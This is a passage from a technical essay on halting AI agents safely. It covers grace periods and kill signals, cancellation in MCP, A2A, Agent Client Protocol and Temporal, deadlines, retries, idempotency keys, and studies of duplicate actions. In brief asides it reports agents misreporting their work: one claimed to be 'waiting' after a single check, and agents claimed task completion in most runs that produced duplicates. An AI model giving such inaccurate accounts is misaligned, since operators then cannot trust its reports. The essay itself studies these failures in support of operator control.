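A rough calculation shows how the two costs compare. Let p be the probability that the tool obeys SIGTERM at once and exits cleanly. If it doesn't, it goes on producing r effects per second, each costing h to put right, until the grace period g runs out. A kill damages a file with probability q, and the repair costs c. An immediate kill then has an expected cost of qc, while waiting first has an expected cost of (1 − p)(rgh + qc). Waiting is better when

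p·q·c > (1 − p)·r·g·h.

Suppose each wrong invoice costs €5 to correct, and killing the script damages the firm's ledger one time in ten, with each repair costing €200. Waiting 30 seconds before killing the script is worthwhile only if it exits on SIGTERM at least 79% of the time. For a 5-second wait, the threshold is 38%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a long grace period is a bad default for tools that act on the outside world.

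Instead of guessing p, the operator can usually send SIGTERM to each tool in a test and see whether it handles the signal. Most tools will probably either handle the signal every time or never handle it. Those that handle it can have a grace period as long as their clean-up needs, and the runtime can kill the rest immediately. This is a reason to set the period separately for each tool.

On Linux and macOS, a runtime can also pause a process instead of killing it or letting it run. It does this with the signal SIGSTOP, which the process can't ignore. Pausing the whole process group would keep the script from sending anything more while someone decides whether a kill is safe. But a paused process still holds its locks, and another signal can resume it, so someone still has to decide whether to kill it.

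### A true result for each call

Jin and colleagues point out that some model interfaces require a result for every tool call in the conversation, so the runtime has to write one even for a call that never ran. Joshi sorts the possible endings of a call into 13 classes, each with its own message to the model. The runtime might write these results for the billing agent's five calls.

| Call at the halt | What the runtime established | Result to record |
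|---|---|---|
| Email awaiting approval | It withdrew the question | Did not run; nobody refused it |
| First queued call | It deleted the entry | Did not run; the operator halted the agent |
| Second queued call | It deleted the entry | Did not run; the operator halted the agent |
| PDF command | The process group ended after SIGTERM, and 13 complete files are on disk | Stopped before finishing; 13 of 40 files exist |
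| Customer list on a worker thread | The thread was still running at the deadline | Still running; outcome unknown, check before repeating |

If the PDF command had needed SIGKILL, the runtime should also note in the result that the last file may be incomplete. The runtime can write the first three results immediately, but it has to wait for step 7 to write the other two. Until then, the accurate status is "stopping".

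The wording also affects what the model does if the operator later resumes the agent. In Agentao, the result of a denied or cancelled call includes an instruction not to attempt the denied action by other means. That makes sense after a refusal, because Jin and colleagues want to keep the model from working around a policy decision. After a halt, it could mislead the model, since nobody has decided that the email was wrong. Joshi treats it as a fault when a stop closes an approval request and the model is told "denied, do not retry". Separate wording for the two cases takes little effort and lets a resumed agent ask for approval again.

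The runtime may crash during the halt, perhaps because someone killed it to end the worker thread. Joshi's rule is to log each call with side effects before its tool starts. After a crash, the runtime can then find the calls with no result in the log and mark them as unknown. As a precaution, Crewroom also marks calls that never started as unknown.

The runtime also needs to log the halt itself. In one of Joshi's corner cases, a crash marker survives a deliberate stop, so the next start resumes work that a person had ended. If the runtime reads the halt entry first when it starts, it can stay stopped until the operator releases it.

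## Cancelling calls held by a remote server

If a tool runs on a remote server, the runtime can't kill its process. It can only send a cancellation request in the form the protocol defines, and the server's code determines how the server handles it.

Suppose the billing firm's accountants run the tool server. One call sends a single invoice, which takes well under a second. Another emails 2,000 annual statements at one per second, which takes just over half an hour. The operator halts the agent while both calls are open.

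### Cancelling a request under MCP

In the current version of MCP, dated 2026-07-28, the client signals cancellation differently on each of the two transports. Over standard input and output (stdio), which is used for local servers, the client sends a notification with the request's ID and, optionally, a reason. Over HTTP, the client closes the stream on which it is waiting for the response.

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to treat a closed stream as a cancellation and to send nothing more about that request. But it only recommends that the server stop the work, so a server can meet every requirement and still email the remaining statements.

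Over stdio, a server may ignore a cancellation notification in three cases:

- It doesn't recognize the request ID.
- It has already finished processing the request.
- The request can't be cancelled.

The server determines which requests can't be cancelled. These might reasonably include calls to a tool that sends payments to a bank, but they might also include calls to any tool whose developer never wrote the code to stop it.

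When a server cancels a request, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that it send no response. MCP uses the JSON-RPC message format, in which notifications get no reply, and its cancellation rules follow the same "fire and forget" pattern. The client has stopped waiting and no longer needs an ordinary response, and over HTTP it has already closed the stream that would have carried one.

During a halt, the runtime cannot tell from this silence what happened to the call. If it cancels the statement job over stdio and receives no response, the server may have stopped before the first email or after the six hundredth. The server may also have missed the notification, or it may be unable to cancel the job and still be sending emails. It cannot confirm a stop by sending its own cancellation notification, because the current version lets servers send one only to close a subscription.

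A response can still arrive if the server sent it before receiving the cancellation notification. MCP recommends that the client ignore such a response. That suits a chat application whose user no longer needs the result, but a halted runtime should record the response as the call's result, because no other message shows whether the invoice was sent.

Some servers send the client more than the specification recommends. In the Model Context Protocol's C# SDK, a tool stopped by a cancellation raises an error, which the server returns to the client as a cancellation response. The Ruby SDK drops the response in this case, so a runtime that works with many servers can't rely on getting one.

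Over HTTP, the runtime can either close a call's stream to try to stop the call or keep it open to find out how the call ended. The choice should depend on how long the call takes. For the 5 ms database write described earlier, closing the stream has only about a 5% chance of preventing the write, and it loses a response that would arrive within 105 ms. The runtime would do better to leave quick calls open for about a second and then close only those still running. It should close the statement job's stream immediately, because the job sends another email every second.

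### How the meaning of a disconnect changed

The previous version of MCP, dated 2025-11-25, gave servers nearly the opposite instruction. According to Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025), a connection can drop at any time, so the server should not interpret a disconnect as a cancellation. A client that wanted to cancel was supposed to send an explicit notification, over HTTP as well as stdio.

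Under that version, disconnects were part of normal operation. A server could number the messages on a stream, and a client that lost its connection could reconnect, give the last number it received and collect the messages it had missed. Model Context Protocol's *Support SSE polling via server side disconnect* also let a server close the connection before it had an answer, to avoid holding connections open. The client would handle this like a network failure and reconnect. A server that treated every disconnect as a cancellation would have cancelled an unfinished call whenever it closed that call's connection.

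The 2026-07-28 version of the Model Context Protocol removed resumable streams. According to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a request is now lost if its stream breaks, and the client must issue it again as a new request with a new ID. Because clients can no longer resume a closed stream, the designers could use closing the stream as the cancellation signal.

Suppose the runtime closes its connection after the server has sent 600 of the 2,000 statements.

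| | 2025-11-25 version | 2026-07-28 version |
|---|---|---|
| What the server should conclude | The connection dropped, and the client may return | The client cancelled the request |
| What should happen to the other 1,400 statements | The server sends them | The server stops |
| How the runtime can get the response later | By reconnecting, if the server supports it | It can't |
| How the runtime should have cancelled | By sending a notification | By closing the stream, as it did |

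A runtime that halts by closing its streams will therefore not stop a server that follows the older version, and all 1,400 statements will go out. With the opposite mismatch, a client that lets a connection lapse, planning to reconnect later, could lose a job that nobody wanted to stop.

A runtime can avoid both mistakes because the two sides agree on a version, and both versions require the client to name it in an HTTP header. On a 2025-11-25 connection, the runtime should send the notification and keep the stream open. This older rule has a small advantage over closing the stream, which brings no reply. The notification is a separate HTTP request, and a server that accepts it must answer with the status "202 Accepted", so the runtime at least knows that its message arrived.

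What a server does after a disconnect can also depend on how the developer configured it, not just on the version number. In the C# SDK's stateless mode, the cancellation token that a tool receives is tied to the HTTP request, so a disconnect cancels the tool. In stateful mode, the token is tied to the session, which can outlast a dropped connection. Anyone who relies on a disconnect to halt an agent should test it against each server.

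The new rule improves halting in one way. If the runtime crashes or an operator kills it, the operating system closes its connections, and every server that follows the rule should begin to stop. Under the older version, killing the runtime left the remote calls running. The protection is weaker if the runtime's machine loses power or its network link, because the server receives no signal that the connection has closed and may take minutes to detect it. A proxy between the runtime and the server can also keep its own connection to the server open after the runtime has disconnected.

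### Long-running tasks

Few connections reliably stay open for half an hour, so MCP also lets a server answer a slow call with a handle that the client can use to check on the work later. Bansal and Chang (2025) proposed this in *Tasks* because a client couldn't check the state of a tool call. If the server had dropped the call, the client couldn't tell whether a response would ever come.

Developers had worked around the problem by offering separate tools for starting a job, checking its status and fetching its result. This relied on the model to check the job, which it did unreliably. Bansal and Chang describe a research tool at Amazon whose agent sometimes checked once and then ended its turn, claiming to be "waiting". The workaround also makes the job harder to stop, because it isn't on the runtime's list of open calls.

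MCP's tasks let the runtime see that the job is still open. In the current design, the statement job would run as follows:

1. The runtime calls the tool and declares that it supports tasks.
2. The server decides to run the call as a task. It stores the task and replies with a task ID, the status "working" and a suggested polling interval, such as five seconds.
3. The runtime polls by sending tasks/get at about that interval, and each reply gives the current status.
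4. If the server needs more information, the status becomes "input_required" until the runtime supplies it.
5. The task ends as "completed", "failed" or "cancelled". These are terminal states, which never change afterwards.

To cancel the task, the runtime sends tasks/cancel with the task ID. An ordinary cancellation notification doesn't work for tasks.

Tasks first appeared as an experimental feature in the 2025-11-25 version of the Model Context Protocol (Model Context Protocol, *Tasks*, 2025). The designers later moved them into a separate extension and changed how cancellation works (Model Context Protocol, *Tasks*).

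| | 2025-11-25 feature | Tasks extension |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses to run a call as a task | The client asks for it, if the tool allows it | The server |
| Reply to tasks/cancel | The task, already marked "cancelled" | An empty acknowledgement |
| Duty to stop the work | The server should attempt it | None |
| Status after the reply | "Cancelled" for good | Possibly still "working", and later any terminal state |
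| Reply if the task has already ended | An error | An empty acknowledgement, if the server still knows the task |
| Finding a task whose ID the client has lost | By asking for a list, if the server offers one | Not possible |

Under the 2025-11-25 feature, a task can be marked "cancelled" while its work continues. The server has to change the status before it replies to tasks/cancel, but it only has to try to stop the work. Once a task is cancelled, it must keep that status "even if execution continues to completion or fails". The server may also delete the task's record immediately, leaving the runtime with nothing to poll.

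In the extension, the reply to tasks/cancel no longer includes a status. According to the Model Context Protocol's accepted proposal for the extension, a separate worker often decides later whether to honour a cancellation, so an immediate status would often just repeat what the next poll would show. The task can remain "working" after the acknowledgement. If the work finishes before the cancellation takes effect, the task can end as "completed", and the runtime also gets the result. This makes it easier to find out what a cancellation did.

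The extension's cancellation rules omit the sentence about execution continuing, but they don't require the work to end before the server marks a task "cancelled". In the official C# SDK, the built-in task handling changes the status to "cancelled" before it signals the tool's cancellation token, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a page of the SDK's documentation. If the tool ignores the token and finishes anyway, its result can't replace the status, since the task is already in a terminal state.

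Suppose tasks/cancel reaches such a server after the tool has sent 630 statements, and the tool checks its token after every hundred. The runtime's next poll shows "cancelled", but the tool sends 70 more statements over the next 70 seconds. If the tool never checks, it sends all of the remaining 1,370, which takes about 23 minutes. A more careful server could leave the status at "working" until the tool had returned. Both servers comply with the extension, so a "cancelled" status doesn't show whether the tool has stopped. Measuring halting therefore requires evidence from the tool, such as a tool-side log.

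In the extension, the "completed" status includes tool calls that returned an error, so it doesn't show that the tool did what the model asked. "Failed" covers protocol errors, but a server may also mark a task as failed once the task's storage period has run out. A statement job marked as failed may have sent hundreds of statements and could still be sending them.

The extension allows a client to delete everything it holds about a task as soon as it sends tasks/cancel. For a halt, the runtime should keep the task ID and continue polling, as Bansal and Chang recommended in the original proposal. They reasoned that a cancellation notification doesn't confirm that it was received. The extension's acknowledgement provides that confirmation, but the runtime still needs to poll to learn how the task ended.

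The runtime should also save each task ID to disk as soon as it arrives. Servers no longer offer a list of tasks, so a runtime that crashes and loses an ID can't ask the server for it again. The designers had good reason to remove the list, because a server often can't tell which tasks belong to which client, and a badly restricted list could reveal one client's tasks to another.

A halt can also arrive after the server creates a task but before the runtime receives its handle. The server must store the task before it replies, so if the runtime closes the stream at this point, the server may be left with a task that the runtime can't identify. Some servers may cancel the task when the stream closes, but the runtime shouldn't count on this because tasks have their own cancellation method. If a tool is known to return tasks, it's safer to wait a moment for the handle and then send tasks/cancel.

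### Cancelling another agent's task

The remote party may itself be an agent. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for agents from different developers to exchange work. The billing agent might use it to ask a collection agency's agent to chase late payers. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes the systems it connects as "potentially opaque". The caller sees a task object but not the work the remote agent does on the task.

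A2A's cancel operation returns the task object (Google Cloud, *Package lf.a2a.v1*). The agent will try to cancel the task, but this may fail because the task has already finished or doesn't support cancellation, according to a client library's documentation (pub.dev, *cancelTask method*). A2A has a specific error, TaskNotCancelableError, for a task that can't be cancelled (General Intelligence Systems' copy of the specification). An explicit refusal is much more useful than MCP's lack of a response, because the operator knows at once to telephone the agency.

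The task object also includes a history and any output produced so far, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, so the reply may show how far the agent had got. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* says callers should expect no further updates on a task if the agent supports cancelling it, so this reply may be the last the caller receives. An agent that kept working without sending updates would look the same to the caller as one that had stopped.

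The collection agent may have its own tool calls running when the cancellation arrives, such as an email and an automated phone call, and it faces the same difficulties in stopping them as the billing agent does. Its reply to the cancellation covers those calls only if it waited for them to end before replying.

### A required response in the Agent Client Protocol

Cancellation of single requests began as a proposal for the Agent Client Protocol in November 2025 and became part of the protocol in June 2026. Either side can send `$/cancel_request` with the ID of an open request, but the receiver is free to ignore it.

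Unlike MCP, the Agent Client Protocol requires a response to the original request in every case. If the work finished before the cancellation took effect, the receiver sends the normal response. If it cancelled the work, it sends either an error with the code −32800 or a valid response that may contain partial results. A server that had sent 600 statements could report that in its response, whereas under the MCP rules it would send no response.

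The error means that the request stopped executing early, but work the request started may still be running. Suppose an editor asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent asks the editor to run the project's tests in a terminal. If the editor cancels its request, the agent may stop and report the cancellation while the tests keep running. To stop them, the agent has to send its own cancellation request for the terminal command, which the protocol permits but doesn't require. A runtime that uses this protocol to cancel calls should therefore keep every nested request on its list of open calls until that request has a response.

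### Temporal's choice of when to report cancellation

Temporal is a system for running long processes that need to survive crashes. A program called a workflow coordinates the steps. Each step that acts on the outside world, such as emailing statements, is an activity, which usually runs on another machine. When a workflow cancels an activity, the developer chooses at what point the workflow receives notice of the cancellation.

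Temporal's *ActivityCancellationType* gives three options:

- TRY_CANCEL sends a cancellation request and immediately reports to the workflow that the activity is cancelled.
- WAIT_CANCELLATION_COMPLETED sends the request and waits for the activity to finish cancelling.
- ABANDON sends no request but still reports the activity as cancelled.

With either TRY_CANCEL or ABANDON, the workflow may continue as if the activity had been cancelled while the activity is still sending statements. ABANDON is suitable when the workflow no longer needs the result and the activity can harmlessly keep running, but it is the wrong choice when the activity must stop.

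Waiting gives much better evidence, but it can take a long time. An activity receives the request only when it sends a heartbeat, a periodic message reporting that it is still running. If the statement activity sends one heartbeat a minute, it can email up to 60 more statements before it receives the request. An activity that never sends heartbeats, or that doesn't act on the request, can delay the workflow until it finishes, so the wait needs a deadline, as it does with a local process.

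Temporal's Nexus feature lets a workflow call operations on another service. For these calls, Temporal adds a fourth cancellation option, WAIT_CANCELLATION_REQUESTED, which waits for the cancellation request to be delivered. Temporal's *NexusOperationCancellationType* warns that with TRY_CANCEL, the request may never be delivered if the calling workflow exits too soon. Any agent runtime can easily lose cancellation requests in the same way. If an operator orders a halt and kills the runtime a moment later, some requests may still be waiting to go out. The runtime should send them all and allow time for delivery before it exits.

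Temporal's Python documentation defines each Nexus cancellation option by what is guaranteed to have happened when the caller is notified of the cancellation. Agent protocols could usefully define their cancellation options the same way.

The table compares the protocols on this basis. "Proof of termination" means a message the caller can take as evidence that the work has ended, assuming the sender reports truthfully.

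| Protocol | Signal | Duty to stop | Acknowledgement | Proof of termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP over HTTP, 2026-07-28 | The client closes the response stream | Should stop | None | None |
| MCP over stdio, 2026-07-28 | A cancellation notification | Should stop, with three exceptions | None | None, unless a response arrives anyway |
| MCP over HTTP, 2025-11-25 | A cancellation notification; a disconnect doesn't count | Should stop, with the same exceptions | "202 Accepted" for the notification | None, unless a response arrives anyway |
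| MCP tasks, 2025-11-25 | tasks/cancel | Should attempt to stop | The task, marked "cancelled" | None, since the work may continue under that status |
| MCP Tasks extension | tasks/cancel | None | An empty reply | "Completed", which comes with the result; "cancelled" isn't enough |
| A2A | A cancel request for the task | The agent attempts it, if it supports cancelling | The updated task, or an error | No guarantee |
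| Agent Client Protocol | $/cancel_request | None | None for the notification itself | The response to the original request, but not for nested work |
| Temporal, TRY_CANCEL | A request that the activity gets through its heartbeat | The activity may ignore it | None from the activity | None |
| Temporal, WAIT_CANCELLATION_COMPLETED | The same | The same | None before the activity ends | The end of the wait |
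| Temporal, ABANDON | None | None | None | None |

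## Handling timeouts, retries and idempotency keys during a halt

When a call goes unanswered, programs usually give up after a time limit and send it again. During a halt, giving up can leave the work running, and resending the call can start the work after the agent was supposed to have stopped.

### Timeouts and deadlines

The caller sends a deadline with the request, and the side executing the request enforces it, whereas a timeout only ends the caller's wait. If the job that emails 2,000 statements at one per second has a 60-second timeout in the runtime, the runtime stops waiting after about 60 statements and the server sends the other 1,940. With a 60-second deadline, the server stops after about 60.

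Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, cite a study of production language model services in which front-end servers returned timeout errors for calls that the back end went on to finish. They also point out that the 600-second default timeout in OpenAI's Python library limits each wait for the next byte rather than the whole attempt. A call can therefore run longer than ten minutes without timing out if data keeps arriving.

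Some systems enforce time limits on the executing side. PostgreSQL's statement_timeout setting makes the server abort any statement that runs longer than the set limit. A gRPC client can send a deadline with a call, but the server's own code still has to check whether the deadline has passed, as it does for any gRPC cancellation.

Deadlines are useful in a halt because they need no further message. A cancellation request may never arrive, but the deadline goes out with the call, so any server that receives the call also has its deadline. If every call carries a 60-second deadline and every server checks it immediately before committing, no call the agent sent before the halt can take effect more than about a minute after it.

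A deadline works best as a clock time, such as 14:01:00. If it's a duration that starts on arrival, such as 60 seconds, a request stuck in a network queue for ten minutes still gets the full 60 seconds. With a clock time, a server whose clock is two seconds slow will accept work two seconds late, but that error is much easier to tolerate.

A job that needs half an hour can't have a one-minute deadline. The runtime could split it into twenty batches of 100 statements and give each batch a deadline of two minutes. A halt then keeps the remaining batches from starting, and the current one ends within two minutes even if the runtime loses contact with the server.

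### Retry timers in every layer

Several programs between the model and the outside world may each retry a failed request, and their retries may not be coordinated. If the runtime, the tool server and the tool server's email library each make three attempts, one call can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 attempts to reach the email company.

Joshi measured this effect in Crewroom, though for model requests rather than tool calls. A relay between the harness and the model provider answered every request with an overload error. The request code tried three times in each round, and the turn loop around it ran six rounds with a wait between them, so the harness sent 18 requests over about 260 seconds in each of three runs. The screen never showed more than "try 2 of 10" because the counter restarted each round, and the log recorded the failure as "after 3 attempts". The screen also showed a give-up time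 that was about five minutes too late. Three runs of one program can't show how common the fault is, but the multiplication follows from the code and would happen under any overload that lasted long enough.

A halt during such an episode has to cancel the timers in both layers. If the runtime stops only the inner attempts after the first request, the outer loop can still run five more rounds and send 15 requests. If it stops only the outer loop, the inner layer can send two more. A layer may also treat the cancellation as a failure and retry. Joshi lists this as a corner case, where the harness counts a stop during a retry wait as one more failure. Each layer therefore needs a separate "cancelled" status that never triggers a retry, and it should check for a halt immediately before every attempt.

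The runtime can't clear retry timers on a tool server that someone else runs. Suppose the server tries to send an invoice at 14:00, fails, and schedules retries for 14:01, 14:05 and 14:21. If the operator halts the agent at 14:03 and looks for active work, they find none because the call exists only as a timer. The invoice then goes out at 14:05. A call waiting for a retry is still open, so when the server receives a cancellation request for it, the server should delete the timer as well as stop any running code.

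It helps to allow retries in only one layer. Joshi's rule is that no layer should retry a failure that another layer has already retried, though Crewroom itself breaks this rule. The runtime seems the best layer for retrying tool calls, because it receives the halt directly and can record every attempt. Its operator would then turn off automatic retries in the client libraries and, where possible, in the tool servers.

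### How a server handles an idempotency key

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains how idempotency keys work at a payments company. If the billing agent charges a customer's card €1,200 through version 1 of Stripe's interface, the steps are as follows:

1. *Creating the key.* The runtime generates a random identifier for the charge and sends it in a header called Idempotency-Key.
2. *Storing the result.* Once the server has begun to execute the request, it saves the status code and body of its response under the key. If it rejects the request earlier, for example because a parameter is invalid, it saves nothing.
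3. *Comparing parameters.* When another request arrives with the same key, the server compares its parameters with the original ones. If the amount is now €1,300, the server returns an error.
4. *Handling concurrent attempts.* If the first attempt is still executing, the server answers the second with a conflict error, status 409. It doesn't save this error, so a later retry can still get the real result.
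5. *Replaying the result.* If the first attempt has finished, the server returns the saved response without charging the card again. A header, Idempotent-Replayed, marks the response as a repeat.
6. *Expiry.* The server keeps the key for at least 24 hours and may then delete it. A request with a deleted key counts as new.

Steps 2 and 4 are reliable only if the server checks for the key and records it in one atomic operation before starting work. If it did these separately, two simultaneous attempts could both find no key and both charge the card.

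A replayed response can also leave the caller unsure whether the operation took effect. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, a caller should treat a 500 status as indeterminate because the operation may have had side effects before the error. The server saves the 500 like any other response, so repeating the request with the same key returns the same 500, even if Stripe has since repaired the failed operation.

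Other providers use the same idea with different details. Adyen, another payments company, answers a duplicate that arrives during the first attempt with the message "request already processed or in progress". This message doesn't distinguish a finished request from one still running, a difference that matters during a halt. Chargebee, a subscription billing service, treats a repeat as a replay for 30 minutes (*Idempotent requests*), and version 2 of Stripe's API does so for 30 days.

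*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes a standard header for requests that create or change something. It was an Internet Engineering Task Force draft, set to expire on 18 April 2026. Because a draft isn't binding, a runtime has to follow each provider's own rules and record how long each provider keeps idempotency keys.

### A same-key retry after a halt

Suppose the runtime sends the €1,200 charge at 14:00:00 and the operator halts the agent at 14:00:03, before any response arrives. The operator wants to know whether the customer has paid. Resending the charge with the same key to find out might not be harmless, even though the key is meant to make retries safe. The table shows what would happen under version 1 of Stripe's interface.

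| State of the first attempt | What the retry does | Charges to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Committed, but the network lost the response | Returns the stored result | One, from the first attempt |
| Still executing | Returns a conflict error | One, if the first attempt succeeds |
| Ended with a 500 error | Returns the same error | Zero or one |
| Never arrived | Performs the charge | One, from the retry |
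| Delayed in the network | Performs the charge; the delayed original then has no further effect | One, from the retry |
| Committed, and the server has since deleted the key | Performs the charge again | Two |

In the fourth and fifth rows, the retry used to check on the payment charges the customer. The key ensures that the customer pays only once, but without the retry the customer in the fourth row would have paid nothing. A same-key retry is therefore a new dispatch, and the runtime should block it during a halt like any other. In version 2, if the first attempt failed halfway, Stripe responds to a retry by trying to complete the remaining work, which is useful in normal operation but the opposite of what a halted agent's operator wants.

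The key also doesn't cancel the first attempt. In the second row, the charge goes ahead while the retry gets a conflict error, and in the fifth, it would have gone ahead without a retry. At Stripe, an operator can't block a delayed request by first using its key on a deliberately invalid one, because Stripe doesn't save the results of requests that fail validation, so the key stays free for the original.

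A service could support halting by letting callers close an idempotency key. If the operation had already committed, the server would return its result. If not, it would mark the key as closed and refuse any later request that used it. A single exchange would then tell the operator whether the operation had committed and prevent a delayed request from executing. Neither of Stripe's two guides to idempotency keys describes a way to close a key.

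The safe way to check whether a call took effect is to read the service's records. Stripe recommends retrieving the relevant object, looking up the request in its dashboard and listening for the notifications it sends when something changes. It also advises callers to put their own identifier in each object they create. The billing agent could attach its invoice number to the charge, so the operator could search for it even if the runtime never received a charge ID.

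An idempotency key may have expired by the time the operator resumes the agent. Stripe limits retries of an unresolved operation to the first 24 hours. After that, it advises callers to find out what happened before retrying with either the old key or a new one. An agent halted at 17:00 on Friday and resumed at 9:00 on Monday has been stopped for 64 hours, so it may charge some customers twice if it retries unfinished charges with their original keys. With a 30-minute window, a halt of just over half an hour creates the same risk. The runtime should therefore save each key to disk with the time of its first use, and on resuming it should not rely on expired keys to prevent duplicate charges.

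### When a check finds nothing

A read can also mislead if it happens before the effect does. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how often this leads agents to act twice. The test environment simulated six services, including social media posting, billing and email, and could make a chosen call fail in any of twelve ways. A ledger recorded every effect that occurred. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine recent models, some in a minimal agent loop and others in three production harnesses. The instructions normally ended by asking that every action happen exactly once.

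One type of failure was a late commit. Suppose the task is to announce a software release. The agent publishes a post, and the call times out while the request is still on its way. The agent lists the posts on the platform, finds none, and publishes again. The first request then goes through, 90 simulated seconds after it was sent, and both posts appear.

| What went wrong | What the agent saw | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
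|---|---|---|---|
| The effect occurred but the network lost the response | A timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The effect occurred but the server reported an error | A 500 error | 8% | 47% |
| The request took effect late | A timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The agent saw the same timeout in the first and third rows. Checking before retrying almost eliminated duplicates when the effect had already occurred, but it didn't help when the request was still in flight. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, still produced duplicates in 25% of late-commit episodes. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying produced a duplicate. Almost all of them were using services whose listings lag behind, and they waited out the documented lag starting from the error, when the effect had not yet occurred.

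These rates apply only to calls that Li made fail in a particular way, using simulated services, so they don't measure how often real requests commit late. No episode included a halt, but a halt creates the same uncertainty because the operator has to interpret an empty search result while requests may still be in flight.

Li also proves that checking can't solve the problem if the delay has no known limit. After a timeout, the request may never execute, or it may execute after a delay. Until the delayed effect becomes visible, every read returns the same result in both cases. An agent that reliably finishes the task in the first case has to resend the request at some point, say within ten minutes. If the delay in the second case is longer than that, the agent has seen the same results and resends there too, so the action happens twice once the original request executes.

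A halted agent doesn't have to finish the task, so it can avoid a duplicate by not repeating the request. In the 84 late-commit episodes where the agent never repeated the request, 99% ended with exactly one effect. The agent still has to record what happened to the call, and any rule that records "did not happen" after a fixed wait will be wrong whenever the delay is longer than the wait. If a search for the call's effect finds nothing, the agent should therefore record the outcome as unknown.

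If a request can't take effect more than Δ seconds after dispatch, and its effect takes up to λ seconds to show up in searches, then a search made Δ + λ seconds after dispatch will show conclusively whether the request took effect. For example, with a server-enforced deadline of 60 seconds and an email search that lags by up to 120 seconds, the operator can find out whether an email was sent by searching three minutes after dispatch. Without such a deadline, the operator has to guess Δ.

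Li tested how long to wait before checking whether a late request had taken effect. When every late request took 90 seconds, waiting 60 seconds before checking gave exactly one effect in 43% of episodes, and waiting 120 seconds raised this to 99%. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, an hour's wait was long enough for only 82% of them. In the other 18%, an operator who searched an hour after dispatch would find nothing and then see a late effect. Li chose the delays, so the percentages wouldn't carry over to a real service, but any service with occasional very long delays would show the same pattern.

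Being able to check whether a write had taken effect sometimes made the agents less careful. In episodes where the write had taken effect despite an error or timeout, frontier models produced duplicates 13% of the time for writes they couldn't check, compared with 28–31% for ordinary writes they could check. They usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew the true state, about the writes they couldn't check, but they trusted a check even when it couldn't show a request still in flight. A halt procedure that searches once and reports "no effect found" could mislead its operator in the same way.

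Keys prevented most duplicates. When Li changed the services so that every such write accepted a key, four models used one in 98% of episodes, and their late-commit duplicates fell from 61% to 9%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or had changed the key for the retry, in one case by adding "-retry1". It would be safer for the runtime to create one key per operation and overwrite any key the model supplies.

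A count of open calls can miss the double delivery in the last row of the table, because the runtime receives a success message and closes the call. If the second copy of the request arrives late, it can take effect after the call is closed, and even after a halt. An idempotency key sent with the original request prevents this, because both copies carry it. Without a key, the returned result shows what the first copy did, and the runtime has no way to detect the second. The agent's own report is little help, since the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

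### Checking without retrying

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) built a tool wrapper into the runtime that checks whether a call made its intended change, so the check doesn't depend on the model. The wrapper runs this check after a timeout or another ambiguous result. It retries only if the change is missing, and it reuses the same idempotency key.

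They compared this wrapper with an ordinary agent in 300 simulated runs, using one small model on two office tasks. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced duplicates from 72% to 20% of runs on a task that included sending a welcome message, and from 76% to 20% on one that recorded an invoice. Each figure comes from 25 runs. The comparison favors the wrapper because they instructed the ordinary agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. When Li tried a similar wrapper, without the keys, on models that already tended to check, it made little difference. Claude Opus 5.5 produced duplicates in 23% of episodes with or without it, and the rate for the weakest of the four models fell from 40% to 35%.

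A smaller test by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues is more relevant to halting. It compared three ways of responding to an ambiguous result on the welcome-message task.

| Response | Task completed correctly | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | About 58% | About 42% |
| Check, and never retry | About 80% | About 20% |
| Check, then retry if the change is missing | About 72% | About 28% |

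A halted runtime should use the second response, which did not reduce task completion in this test. The gap between the second and third rows may well be due to chance, and the researchers describe the two as comparable. If the gap is real, a plausible reason is that each retry gives the simulated faults another opportunity to cause problems.

The wrapper's check can return "true", "false" or "unknown", but if the answer is still "unknown" when the attempts run out, the published algorithm reports a failure. A person reading that report might send the welcome message by hand, and the customer could get two. For a halt, the wrapper should report "unknown" instead.

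The wrapper computes the idempotency key from the agent's identity, the action, its content and a rounded timestamp. The wrapper's own retries reuse the key from the first attempt. But if an operator halts the agent and later resumes it, the agent may repeat the call, and the wrapper then recomputes the key. If it rounds the timestamp down to the hour, a call at 14:50 and its repeat at 15:20 get different keys, and the server treats them as separate operations. To avoid this, the runtime can save the first key with the operation and reuse it after the halt.

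Li also tested automatic retries in a client library, where the model never sees the first failure. Across four models, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the library repeated the action before anything could check whether it had already happened. This is another reason to turn off such retries in layers that the runtime doesn't control.

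### Retries and cancellation under overload

When many halted agents share one overloaded server, cancelling their calls isn't enough if something keeps resending them. Zhang and Wang studied this for calls to vLLM, a program that runs language models on graphics processors (GPUs). These calls are model requests, not tool calls, but the pattern could arise on any busy server where callers time out and retry.

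In their main experiment, the request rate started at 60% of the server's capacity, rose to 270% for 107 seconds and then returned to 60% for 12 minutes. Each caller timed out after 120 seconds and retried up to three times. The table shows what happened to the requests that arrived in those last 12 minutes, for one of the three models tested.

| Retries | Cancellation when a caller gives up | Requests that got a complete response | Time until normal service |
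|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0% | Not within 12 minutes |
| On | On | 13–15% | Not within 12 minutes |
| Off | Off | 72–75% | 8–9 minutes |
| Off | On | 89–91% | 6 minutes |

Across all of Zhang and Wang's experiments with both retries and cancellation on, 12–38% of these later requests got a response. In the runs they traced, every recorded cancellation reached the server within half a second. The problem seems to have been the queue, which was about 120 seconds long. A cancelled request's retry joined the back, and by the time it reached the front, its own 120-second timeout had almost expired. Retries that started typically did so less than half a second before they timed out.

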